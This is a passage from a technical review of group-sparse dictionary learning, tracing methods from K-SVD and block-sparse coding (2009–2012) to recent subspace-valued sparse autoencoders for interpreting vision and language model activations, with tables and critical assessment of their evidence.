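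Eldar and Mishali's sum model avoids this problem because a known list of 4,096 planes describes all $7\times10^{53}$ combinations. The group-sparse dictionaries that researchers now train on activations have to learn such a list. In a synthetic test by Fel and colleagues, these dictionaries recovered features that two published mixture-type methods broke up or collapsed.

The union model can still be a fair approximation if one group dominates. If one active group has a norm of 10, the other 19 have norms of 1, and all are perpendicular to each other, the largest group accounts for 84% of the squared length. The point then lies close to that group's plane, and the other groups act as noise. If all 20 have the same norm, each accounts for 5%.

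### Prompts and atoms as data points

A researcher can also choose inputs so that only one feature varies. In a set of prompts that are identical except for the weekday, the other active features contribute nearly the same vector to every activation, so the activations lie in a plane shifted from the origin by that vector. Elhamifar and Vidal handle such affine subspaces by requiring each point's coefficients to add up to 1, so that the constant part cancels. With a single template, however, principal component analysis finds the plane just as well. Clustering is useful when a collection mixes several kinds of variation and nobody has labelled which kind each prompt shows. As with Kohonen's episodes, someone first has to write prompts in which the feature varies.

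Dictionary atoms fit the union model better than activations do, because each atom is ideally a direction from one feature instead of a sum over many. If an SAE has split a plane into many atoms, those atoms all lie in the plane. Suppose three of them lie at 0°, 45° and 90°. The outer two have a cosine similarity of zero, so comparing only those two would suggest they are unrelated. Sparse subspace clustering can write the middle atom as 0.71 times each of the other two, which links all three, unless a combination of other atoms has a lower ℓ1 norm. Clustering Engels and colleagues' 25,000 atoms for GPT-2 small would take 625 million coefficients, which is feasible.

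Many atoms probably represent ordinary one-dimensional features and belong to no plane. Soltanolkotabi and Candès' test for outliers could identify them. Writing a point that belongs to no subspace in terms of the others incurs a large penalty, which grows like the square root of the dimension of the whole space. For 25,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, their rule would classify an atom as an outlier if its penalty exceeds about 7.2. The atom at 0° in the example above has a penalty of 2.4. Their threshold assumes that outliers point in random directions. Trained atoms may not, so the threshold would need to be checked on each dictionary.

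Like cosine similarity, the method misses a plane that the SAE represents with exactly two perpendicular atoms, which would look like two outliers.

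## Learning the dictionary and its groups together, 2009–2012

Between 2009 and 2012, several researchers learned grouped dictionaries from data. Some fixed the grouping beforehand, and others inferred it from which atoms were active on the same inputs. Atoms that span one plane tend to be active together, even when they are perpendicular and comparing their directions would not group them. The recovery theorems of Eldar and colleagues do not cover this learning problem because they assume the dictionary and its groups are known.

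### Alternating between the code and the atoms

Let the columns of $X$ be the data vectors and the columns of $Z$ their codes. Ordinary dictionary learning tries to solve

$$\min_{D,Z}\ \|X - DZ\|^2 \quad\text{subject to at most } k \text{ nonzero entries in each column of } Z.$$

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, so the usual algorithms, like Olshausen and Field's, alternate between computing sparse codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary's atoms with the codes fixed.

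K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced in 2006, updates one atom at a time. It takes the data vectors that use the atom, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and finds the direction that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible. This direction becomes the new atom, and the algorithm updates the atom's coefficients at the same time. The search can end at a local minimum, so the result depends on the starting dictionary, which is often a random sample of the data.

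### Merging atoms that are active together

Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar's *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010) extended K-SVD to dictionaries whose groups are not known in advance. The published version, with Zelnik-Manor as first author, appeared in 2012. The user chooses $k$, now the number of active groups per data vector, and a maximum group size $s$. With $s = 1$, the method is ordinary K-SVD.

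Each round begins with every atom in its own group. The algorithm finds an ordinary sparse code with $ks$ nonzero coefficients per data vector, enough for $k$ full groups, and lists the data vectors that use each atom. It then merges the two groups whose lists share the most entries, as long as the new group has at most $s$ atoms, and repeats this until no merge is possible. Each merge reduces the total number of active groups across the data vectors by the number of shared entries.

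The following example is equivalent to one in their paper, with four atoms, four data vectors and $s = 2$.

| Atom | Active on data vectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 4 |

The lists have seven entries in total. Atoms 1 and 3 share two data vectors, so they merge first, and atoms 2 and 4 merge next. Each data vector now uses one group, so the total falls to four, the lowest possible.

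With the groups fixed, block orthogonal matching pursuit computes a new code with at most $k$ active groups per data vector. The algorithm then updates the atoms in each group together. It takes the data vectors that use the group, subtracts the other groups' contributions, and replaces the group's atoms with the strongest perpendicular directions in the remainder, one for each atom.

Updating a group's atoms one at a time can get stuck. Suppose the remainder has a strength of 5 along a direction $u$ and 3 along a perpendicular direction $v$, and the group has two atoms. Atom 2 points along $u$, but its coefficients have the wrong sign, so it contributes −5. K-SVD would also point atom 1 along $u$, with a strength of 10 to compensate. Updating atom 2 would then change nothing, and $v$ would never enter the dictionary. The joint update finds both $u$ and $v$ at once.

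The next round discards the groups and starts merging again from single atoms, so a wrong merge can disappear once the atoms have improved. *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (2025) still uses both steps to separate mixed signals.

The merging rule has two weaknesses for interpreting the groups. It requires no minimum overlap, because Rosenblum and colleagues reasoned that a larger group gives its data vectors more atoms to use, even if the atoms have nothing in common. Atoms therefore merge whenever the size limit allows it, and the output cannot show whether some features need only one direction. The rule also does not correct for overlap that occurs by chance. If two unrelated atoms are each active on 10% of a million inputs, they are both active on about 10,000 of them, so they would merge before two related atoms that are always active together, but on only 5,000 inputs.

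Finally, the rule works only if a point uses several atoms of its group at once. If an SAE represented the weekday circle with one atom per day, almost no input would activate more than one of them.

### Recovery with noise and wrong group sizes

Rosenblum and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They drew 60 random atoms in 30 dimensions, divided them into 20 groups of three, and generated 5,000 data vectors that each combined two groups with random coefficients. They repeated each simulation 50 times. A learned group counted as correct if its subspace was within about 0.6° of a true group's subspace.

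Without noise, the method recovered 93% of the groups, while K-SVD failed to recover the dictionary. The merging step tolerated much more noise when the researchers supplied the true atoms, and its success rate rose quickly to 100% once the noise power fell below about three times the signal power. When the method also had to learn the atoms, it outperformed K-SVD only if the signal power was more than ten times the noise power.

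Above that noise level, K-SVD had a lower reconstruction error than a greedy group method that knew the true atoms and groups. Rosenblum and colleagues concluded that the data no longer had a group structure worth using. But K-SVD had eight coefficients per data vector, while two groups of three provide only six, so part of its advantage probably came from fitting the noise rather than finding better atoms.

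Without noise, the reconstruction error was close to that of the method with the true dictionary for up to three active groups. It was not close for four or more groups of three, which use at least 12 of the 30 dimensions.

In another test, the researchers fixed a random grouping and updated only the atoms. This reconstructed the data better than K-SVD but consistently failed to find the true groups. In principle, a fixed grouping with the right group sizes can still recover them, because the updates can move each group's atoms into any of the true subspaces. The failure probably comes from local minima.

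If the maximum group size $s$ is too small, the method cannot represent the larger groups. If it is too large, the initial code has too many nonzero coefficients, which act as noise in the merging step. Rosenblum and colleagues recommend using the smallest plausible size to compute the initial code and the largest plausible size as the limit on merging. They tried this on 30 groups of two, with a merging limit of three, and recovered a considerable part of the groups, although fewer than in the main simulations.

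Reconstruction quality may not help much in choosing the maximum group size. *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Silva, Chen and colleagues, 2011) used the merging step in a method for filling in missing pixels, with one active group per image patch. With half the pixels missing, raising the maximum from four to eight reduced the mean squared error by only 5 to 6% on the two test images.

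### A fast encoder with pooled coefficients

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Invariant Features Through Topographic Filter Maps*, fixed the groups before training and let the atoms adapt to them. They placed the coefficients on a grid whose opposite edges join, as in topographic ICA, and divided the grid into overlapping square windows called pools. Their training loss for an image patch $x$ is

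$$\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sqrt{\sum_{j\in P_i} w_j z_j^2} + \alpha\,\|z - F(x)\|^2.$$

The middle term sums the group norms of the pools $P_i$, with weights $w_j$ that are largest at the centre of each pool. The last term trains an encoder, $F(x) = g\tanh(Mx + b)$, to predict the code in a single pass, where $M$ is a matrix of filters and $g$ scales each output.

For each patch, training starts from the encoder's prediction and searches for the code $z$ that minimises the loss. It then uses this code to take one gradient step on both the dictionary and the encoder. Finally, it rescales the atoms to unit length. After training, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues needed only the encoder and the pool norms, so they could skip the slow search.

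The dictionary had 400 atoms, learned from patches of 12×12 pixels, and its coefficients were grouped into pools of 6×6. Neighbouring pools were two grid steps apart, so each coefficient belonged to nine of them. Most atoms became localised edges, and atoms in the same pool were similar to one another.

To test invariance, they shifted and rotated image patches and measured how much the pool norms changed. The norms generally changed less than SIFT, a standard hand-designed patch descriptor, although SIFT was more stable for small shifts. The norms also changed less than the outputs of the same method trained with one coefficient per pool, which is good evidence that the pooling caused the invariance.

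The features were about as useful as SIFT for recognising objects. On Caltech 101, a collection of photographs from 102 categories, a linear classifier was 50.9% accurate with the learned features and 51.2% accurate with a version of SIFT that is not invariant to rotation. On handwritten digits, the error rates were 1.0% and 1.5%, respectively.

Like a modern SAE, the model has more atoms than dimensions, a linear dictionary of unit-length atoms, a penalty that favours sparse codes, and a one-pass encoder trained alongside the dictionary. The main differences are as follows.

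| | Kavukcuoglu and colleagues | Typical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Positive or negative, almost never exactly zero | Zero or positive, mostly zero |
| Code that the dictionary reconstructs from in training | Result of a search for each patch | Encoder output |
| Sparsity | Applies to overlapping pools | Applies to single coefficients |
| Used after training | Encoder and pool norms | Encoder and dictionary |

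The dictionary in the 2009 model never reconstructs from the encoder's output, so low training error does not guarantee that the encoder and dictionary work well together. This did not matter for recognition, but it would matter to an interpretability researcher who wants to reconstruct an activation and change part of it. Recent subspace-valued SAEs combine group norms with an encoder trained for reconstruction.

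Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that the exact pool size and overlap had little effect on the kind of features they obtained, so getting useful features with a particular group size is not evidence that the size is correct.

### Groups of patches instead of groups of atoms

The term "group sparse coding" has two meanings. *Group Sparse Coding* (Bengio, Pereira and colleagues, 2009) defines a group as a set of data points, such as all the patches from one image. If the rows of $Z$ are atoms and the columns are patches, its penalty sums the Euclidean norms of the rows. The penalties in the previous sections instead take the norm of several atoms' coefficients within one column.

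The penalties differ even when the coefficients have the same size. In this example, atoms 1 and 2 form a group under one meaning of "group", and patches 1 and 2 do under the other.

| Nonzero coefficients | Penalty with a group of patches | Penalty with a group of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atom 1: 3 on patch 1 and 4 on patch 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Patch 1: 3 on atom 1 and 4 on atom 2 | 7 | 5 |

Grouping the patches of an image encourages reuse of a few atoms across the image, but does nothing to make any two atoms span a plane together. In a language model, grouping the tokens of a document in the same way would favour atoms that are active on many of that document's tokens.

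Bengio and colleagues wanted compact descriptions of images for classification. Under the ordinary absolute-value penalty, each patch used few atoms, but an image used almost all of them at least once. Under the group penalty, an image used an atom throughout or not at all. Bengio and colleagues also penalised the norm of each atom, which removed atoms that contributed too little. On a benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the group penalty gave better classification when the dictionary had to be small, but the ordinary penalty was best when the dictionary could be very large.

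Garrigues and Olshausen use the same term for groups of coefficients in *Group Sparse Coding with a Laplacian Scale Mixture Prior*. The coefficients in a group share a random scale, much as in topographic ICA, but each has a Laplace density instead of a Gaussian one. The joint density then depends on the sum of their absolute values, so the axes within the group still matter.

### Learning from one data point at a time

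Alternating methods process the whole data set in every round, which is slow when the data set is large. Online methods draw one data vector or a small batch at a time, compute its code, and immediately adjust the dictionary. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) reports that this is much faster when there is enough data. Researchers train SAEs in a similar way.

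Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2011), in *Online Group-Structured Dictionary Learning*, combined online learning with overlapping groups. Their penalty on a code $z$, leaving out optional weights, is

$$\Big(\sum_G \|z_G\|^\eta\Big)^{1/\eta},$$

where $\eta = 1$ gives the sum of group norms. Smaller values favour concentrating the code in fewer groups more strongly. For two groups with norms of 3 and 4, the penalty is 7 when $\eta = 1$ and 13.9 when $\eta = 0.5$. If one group has a norm of 5 and the other is zero, it is 5 in both cases. The price is that the penalty is no longer convex when $\eta$ is below 1.

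The method can also learn from data vectors with missing entries and give older data less weight. However, it learns the atoms but not the groups, which the user has to supply.

*Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification* (2012) describes an experiment that also learned overlapping groups. It used 500,000 image patches of 8×8 pixels, 256 atoms and 512 groups of five atoms. Half of the atoms belonged to at most six groups, but 15 belonged to more than 30. The widely shared atoms were coarse patterns. An atom in so many groups is probably a general component of images, such as a gradual change in brightness, rather than part of one multidimensional feature.

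### Proofs of recovery

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that ordinary sparse codes and their dictionary are unique under certain conditions, apart from natural symmetries such as the order of the atoms. Any learning algorithm that reconstructs the data with sufficiently sparse codes must then find the original dictionary. For a group-sparse dictionary, an algorithm can recover at most the list of subspaces.

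Silva and colleagues proved that when each data vector has one active group and no noise, the groups are unique up to their order and an invertible change of basis inside each one. The group sizes need not be known in advance. For complete data, the theorem requires that every small set of atoms is linearly independent, that each group of $d$ atoms is active on more than $d$ data vectors, and that these vectors are in general position. The theorem also covers data with missing entries.

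The proof tests every small set of data vectors. Three vectors span only two dimensions if they come from the same plane and three if they come from different planes, so checking every set of three identifies the planes. Larger sets identify larger subspaces. With 1,000 data vectors, there are 166 million sets of three, but finding an eight-dimensional subspace means checking about $2.7\times10^{21}$ sets of nine. Noise would also break the test, because noisy vectors almost never lie exactly in a plane.

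Grouping greatly reduces the amount of data these conditions require. With 60 atoms, any three of which can be active at once, the corresponding condition for ordinary sparse codes requires four data vectors for each of the 34,220 possible combinations, or 136,880 in total. If the atoms are known to form 20 groups of three, with one group active at a time, 80 vectors are enough, even when it isn't known which atoms belong to which group.

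Silva and colleagues' practical algorithm avoids the exhaustive search, but its guarantee is much weaker. They prove that, for a fixed assignment of data vectors to groups, no step increases the error, so the error converges. However, the atoms may not converge, and the error may not reach its lowest possible value. The proof also does not cover the merging step that chooses the groups.

Silva and colleagues left noise and multiple active groups to future work. Rosenblum and colleagues tested two or more active groups, with and without noise, but only in simulations, and they gave no conditions that guarantee their method finds the true groups.

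## Group-sparse dictionaries on neural network activations, 2024–2026

The grouped dictionaries of 2009–2012 were trained mostly on artificial data and small image patches. In 2024, Engels and colleagues looked for planes in language models by clustering the atoms of ordinary SAEs. In 2026, two teams trained dictionaries on activations with the groups built in. Fel and colleagues tested their block-sparse featurizers mainly on vision models, and Dalili and Mahdavi applied their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) to GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

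### Old components in new dictionaries

Fel and colleagues built three versions that compute the code differently. All three reconstruct an activation as a sum of group contributions and train on the squared reconstruction error.

| Version | Encoder | Active groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A learned matrix, separate from the dictionary | The $k$ groups with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | The transpose of the dictionary, times one learned scale | The $k$ groups with the largest norms |
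| Group lasso | A learned matrix, separate from the dictionary | Groups whose norm exceeds a learned threshold, after block soft-thresholding |

The Grassmannian version also keeps the atoms in each group perpendicular and of unit length, as Eldar and Bölcskei had recommended for block-sparse recovery. Training moves the atoms slightly out of this arrangement, and Fel and colleagues found that correcting them every 20 steps was enough. The group lasso version adds the sum of group norms to the loss. Unlike Kavukcuoglu and colleagues' model, the new dictionaries reconstruct activations from the encoder's output.

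All three versions drop the ReLU that most SAEs apply to their coefficients. With a ReLU, a group of two perpendicular atoms can reach only the points $z_1d_1 + z_2d_2$ with both coefficients non-negative, which make up a quarter of the plane. A group of three perpendicular atoms can reach an eighth of three-dimensional space. The reachable region is a cone, so a single group could represent only 90° of a circle.

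A third atom would only partly solve this. Three atoms spaced 120° apart can reach every point in the plane with non-negative coefficients, but the group norm depends on the angle. A unit vector along one atom has the code (1, 0, 0) and norm 1, while a unit vector halfway between two atoms has the code (1, 1, 0) and norm 1.41. Two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients reach the whole plane, and the group norm equals the length of the group's contribution.

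SASA also uses signed coefficients and keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norms. Its new component is a penalty on the number of dimensions that a group uses. If $E_k$ is the part of the encoder that computes the code of group $k$, and $D_k$ holds the group's atoms, then $D_kE_k$ is the matrix that turns an activation into the group's contribution. The loss adds

$$\lambda\sum_k \|D_kE_k\|_*,$$

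where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If a group exactly reconstructs a plane, its matrix is the projection onto that plane, which has two singular values of 1 and adds $2\lambda$. A further direction adds its own singular value, so the penalty shrinks directions that improve the reconstruction only a little. Unlike the sparse group lasso, this penalty does not depend on the choice of axes inside the group.

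Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on artificial features with one to eight dimensions, using groups of ten atoms. They measured a group's rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. The penalty reduced this rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones, while explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty therefore lowered the rank more for one-dimensional features, but their groups still used about four directions, so a group's rank can overstate its feature's dimension.

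### Recovering known features

Fel and colleagues first tested their dictionaries on artificial activations with 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four features chosen at random from a set of 128, without noise. Half of the features were single directions, and half were curved shapes in two or three dimensions, such as circles, spheres and spirals. For each feature, they found the group whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that group reconstructed. For the plain SAE, they used as many of the best-fitting atoms as the feature had dimensions, in place of a group.

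They also tested two other recent methods with multidimensional units. SMixAE is an autoencoder whose units each have a small internal code. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, describes each activation as a point from one of many low-dimensional regions.

| Method | Variance recovered per feature |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
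| MFA, decoded as a sum | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, modified | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| Plain SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, as published | 0.38 |

MFA scores low because it models activations as lying in a union of subspaces rather than a sum of them. When an activation could belong to several regions, MFA averages their reconstructions with weights that add up to 1. If four perpendicular features of equal length are active and each gets a weight of ¼, the average reproduces only a quarter of each contribution and leaves $(3/4)^2 \approx 56\%$ of the variance unexplained. In the experiment, MFA's overall reconstruction levelled off at about 47% of the variance explained.

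Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces MFA learned but decoded them differently. For each activation, they selected the best-fitting subspaces and fitted them jointly by least squares, sometimes with a short round of further training. This raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88, so MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them wrongly. They call the new decoding a heuristic because it contradicts MFA's assumption that each activation comes from one region.

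The improvement in SMixAE is weaker evidence about ReLUs because Fel and colleagues removed its rectifier and changed its selection rule at the same time. The rectifier was also leaky, so it shrank negative values instead of setting them to zero.

The artificial data follow exactly the model that block-sparse featurizers assume, and Fel and colleagues report each method at its best settings. The test is good evidence that training can find groups when they exist, but no evidence about whether real activations contain them.

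### How many dimensions a visual concept uses

Fel and colleagues then trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, a vision model that learned from unlabeled images. They varied the number of groups, the group size and the number of active groups. Reconstruction improved whenever any of these increased, so they could not use it to identify the right group size.

They compared the dictionaries by description length instead, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a fixed error. The total includes the list of active groups, their coefficients, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, and a share of the dictionary itself. Grouping shortens the list. With four atoms per group, specifying 16 active groups out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, while specifying the same 64 atoms individually out of 16,384 takes about 600.

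The shortest descriptions came from groups of two to four atoms in the Grassmannian version and one to three in the vanilla version, where single atoms were therefore best in some settings. Fel and colleagues caution that description length changes little near these best sizes, and they rely more on the general advantage of grouping than on any particular size.

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, also measured how many dimensions trained groups used. Their measure, the stable rank, is 1 if a group's code varies in only one direction and equals the group size if it varies equally in all directions. They report that its average over 32,000 concepts levelled off at about three, even when groups had 16 atoms. They conclude that most concepts in these vision models have two to four dimensions.

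The estimated number of dimensions depends on the measure. By effective rank, another measure that gives more weight to weak directions, groups of 16 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions used 60% to 66% of their dimensions, or about ten. Groups in the group lasso version used 17%, or fewer than three. The data therefore support the claim that concepts usually vary in more than one direction, but do not establish a specific number of dimensions.

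Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects with the sun at different heights and directions and searched for groups that followed the lighting. The norm of one group tracked the amount of light reaching the object, and another group responded to cast shadows. Both were active on all twelve objects. Brightness is a single quantity, so the first group's behaviour does not show that its feature needs several dimensions.

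In another test, they looked for the group that best detected each ImageNet class. Groups beat single atoms at every sparsity level, but the researchers fitted a direction inside each group to the class labels, which gives larger groups more freedom to fit. A classifier that used the whole code recognised objects better than one trained on the raw activations, but it was not better at outlining them or estimating depth.

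### One group for all curves

The image network InceptionV1 contains neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and SAE atoms trained on the network do the same. Fel and colleagues found that one Grassmannian group with 16 atoms was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve rotates through the angle $\theta$, the group's contribution $m(\theta)$ traces a closed path, which they split into Fourier components:

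$$m(\theta) = \sum_\omega \big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta + b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

Here $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed vectors, and component $\omega$ circles its own plane $\omega$ times during one full rotation of the curve. Turning the curve by 180° leaves the $\omega=2$ component unchanged. The first three components account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

Any path can be split this way, so the researchers checked whether noise could produce the higher components. They replaced everything except the first component of the input with random noise of equal energy and passed the result through the same group. The table shows the percentage of variance in each component.

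| | $\omega=1$ | $\omega=2$ | $\omega=3$ | $\omega=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Group's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Same group, first component plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The higher components clearly come from the network, but they need not be separate features. A neuron that responds only to a narrow range of orientations has a bump-shaped response, which always contains higher Fourier components. The network could produce all of them with ordinary curve detectors.

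The result also shows that representing one angle can require a large subspace, since the first three components take up six dimensions. A group of two atoms would capture at most about 59% of the variance in this group's contribution, and other groups would have to represent the rest.

Fel and colleagues' evidence from diffusion models is only visual. When they changed the position inside a group related to pretzels, the image generator SDXL produced pretzels of different shapes.

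### Two arguments about splitting

Fel and colleagues suspect that group sparsity alone suits language less well than images, because language activations also have structure over time. Dalili and Mahdavi applied group sparsity to language models, and gave two mathematical reasons to expect ordinary SAEs to split features that span several dimensions.

One argument is a lower bound, proved by covering, on the number of atoms $N$ that an SAE needs to reconstruct a feature of length $t$ in $m$ dimensions to within a distance $\varepsilon$. If at most $k$ atoms are active on the feature, the SAE can form at most $kN^k$ subspaces. The points within $\varepsilon$ of one subspace cover a share of the feature's sphere that is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{m-k}$. Together these regions must cover a patch of the sphere of fixed size, so $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{m-k}$.

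The bound disappears once $k$ reaches $m$. An SAE with 120 active coefficients can easily use two of them to represent a weekday, so the bound does not explain why the SAE would split the weekday circle.

The limit appears in artificial data with four active features per input. With 64 active coefficients, an SAE used about 32 atoms for each 16-dimensional feature and explained 93% of the variance in the feature's subspace. With 32 active coefficients, it used about 647 atoms and explained only 47%. Four-dimensional features took about eight atoms in both cases. One would expect two atoms per dimension if each direction needs separate atoms for its positive and negative sides.

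The other argument concerns the absolute-value penalty. Suppose two perpendicular atoms span a plane, a feature has length 5 in that plane, and $\lambda = 1$. The penalty shrinks each active coefficient by 1, which leaves a residual of (1, 1) when both are positive. This residual has length 1.41 along the diagonal, which exceeds $\lambda$, so an extra atom in that direction would become active and reduce the loss. For a feature at 45°, the loss falls from 6.07 to 4.5. The block soft-threshold can activate false groups in the same way.

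For a new atom with coordinates $c$ in the old basis, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the average loss falls by at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\|c\|_1-1\big)^2\,P,$$

where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coordinates and $P$ is the share of inputs whose coefficients are all active and agree in sign with $c$. In the example, this is only 0.016, so the bound is much smaller than the improvement at 45°.

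This argument applies to a single feature and does not cover SAEs that keep the $k$ largest coefficients. The proof also adds an atom, whereas a dictionary of fixed size would have to take one from another feature. Dalili and Mahdavi partly address this by proving that a dictionary with duplicate atoms can lower its loss by slightly rotating one of the duplicates. Neither argument proves that training must end in a split feature.

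They also prove that SASA's loss has its minimum when one group holds the whole feature, provided the rank penalty is not too strong and only one group may be active. Two groups that each covered the plane for half of the inputs would add a penalty of $4\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. But if two groups may be active at once, each can take one direction of the plane. The reconstruction is the same and the penalties still add up to $2\lambda$, so the loss does not favour keeping the feature in one group. In practice, SASA allows ten or twenty active groups.

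A related claim is that split features need more training data. The proof compares the number of inputs sufficient to estimate a subspace with the number necessary to reach every atom of a split feature. For a circle in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, with a 10% error and 95% confidence, the formulas give about 529,000 inputs for the subspace and about 86 for the atoms. The proof therefore shows no advantage for SASA on features like the weekdays. It could show one only for features with many dimensions, where the number of atoms grows very quickly.

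### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 small with 4,096 groups of six atoms, 20 of them active per token. They compared it with three SAEs that had the same numbers of atoms, active coefficients and training tokens. One kept the largest coefficients for each token, another kept the largest across a batch, and the third, a Matryoshka SAE, used nested dictionaries. The table gives the best of the three on each measure.

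| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Average absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Average absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automatic interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Prediction quality measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Removing the activation gives a score of 0%. SASA loses 1.3 percentage points and the best SAE loses 0.3, so SASA's loss is small in absolute terms but about four times the SAE's.

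On first letters, SASA had the lowest average absorption in four of nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. On concept families such as weekdays, countries and colours, it had the lowest average in all nine, but in one case the difference was small (58.1% against 58.6%).

The concept-family test scores each group of six atoms together but SAE atoms individually, so part of the difference comes from group size. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two atoms, average absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's 46.4%.

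The member-prediction test used units that detected a family, such as weekdays, and trained a linear classifier to identify the member from the units' codes. Each method could use up to six atoms, but a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. If an SAE had a separate atom for each weekday, this rule would exclude all seven atoms, even though together they would identify the day perfectly. The test is therefore good evidence that a SASA group contains both the family and the member, but much weaker evidence that an SAE dictionary lacks this information. The gap also narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7% when each method could use up to 24 atoms.

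In the interpretability test, a language model writes a description of a unit and uses it to predict where the unit is active. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that SASA scores lower because one group can combine several related values. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional code. The group could represent time in general or contain several features that training merged. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, categories that rarely share a token and lie in separate lower-dimensional parts would count as separate features.

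On Mistral 7B, average first-letter absorption fell from 66.1% for a published SAE to 25.9% for SASA, and SASA reconstructed activations slightly better. This comparison is weaker because the SAE used an older design, had twice as many atoms and kept more than three times as many coefficients active. SASA did not place the months in a single group. Of the eight groups that Dalili and Mahdavi selected for their response to month names, two accounted for 67% of their total activity.

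Another experiment tested whether SASA's groups affect the model's output. In prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", removing the part of the activation at the earlier weekday that lay in the weekday group's subspace reduced the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 90.0%. For months, the probability fell from 86.1% to 40.9%.

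In other prompts, the researchers replaced the earlier name with an unrelated noun and added the group's average contribution for weekdays, at twice its normal length. This raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. The same procedure for months raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%. Vectors of the same length from other groups raised the probability to at most 11.3%.

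These experiments show that the subspaces affect whether the model names a weekday or month, but they do not test whether moving within a group changes which one it names. Adding an average contribution uses a single direction, and Dalili and Mahdavi did not compare it with adding an ordinary SAE atom.

### Features that still split

Researchers outside Fel's team soon found that the new dictionaries had the same problems as earlier methods. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained Grassmannian dictionaries from ten random starting points on artificial data much like Fel and colleagues'. They used 256 groups of three atoms for 128 features, and allowed four active groups because each input contained four features.

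On average, the best group recovered 77% of a feature's variance, well below the 93% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported. The figures are not directly comparable, because Fel and colleagues chose the best of many settings. Some shapes, such as spheres and helices, almost always fitted into one group, while the grouping of others changed from run to run. Most features needed one or two groups, and a few were not recovered even with eight. Every feature fitted into a single group in at least one run, so one group can represent each of them.

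When a feature split, it almost always did so across two nearly perpendicular groups, each holding part of its subspace. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both groups began to respond to the same feature at about the same time, and their subspaces became more alike for a while, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. Each group learns only from inputs on which it is active, and the researchers suspect that this reinforces the differences between the two. They say they do not fully understand the process, because two perpendicular groups would reconstruct the feature best if both were active, and the limit of four active groups discourages that.

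Changing the number of groups did not prevent splitting, even with exactly one group per feature. Allowing more active groups made splitting worse, and with eight active groups for four features, every feature split. This fits the analysis of SASA's penalty, in which dividing a feature between two perpendicular groups does not increase the penalty when more groups can be active than are needed.

Their remedy is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K, which works as follows.

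1. Sort the groups by norm for the current input and accept the largest.
2. Go down the list, skipping any group whose overlap with an accepted group exceeds 0.1. Each skip counts as a win for the accepted group.
3. Stop when $k$ groups have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two groups ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever they meet again.

Overlap is measured only over the directions the groups use. If two groups share a feature, the rule lets only one of them be active at a time, so each has to learn the whole feature. Their overlap then rises above 0.5 and one drops out. Groups that represent different features rarely compete, so they continue to develop separately. The tournament starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because many unrelated groups overlap early in training.

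With correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Jerpelea and Ananthram chose its thresholds on artificial data and report no test on a real model. Real features may have overlapping subspaces, for example when a general concept and a specific one share a direction. The rule could then exclude a group that represents one of these features.

They did train ordinary block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They found that most of the features they examined were spread over several groups, and they had to remove quite a few groups at once to see an effect. They give no figures for this, but the result suggests that the single curve group in InceptionV1 may not be typical.

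### Merged features and mixed sizes

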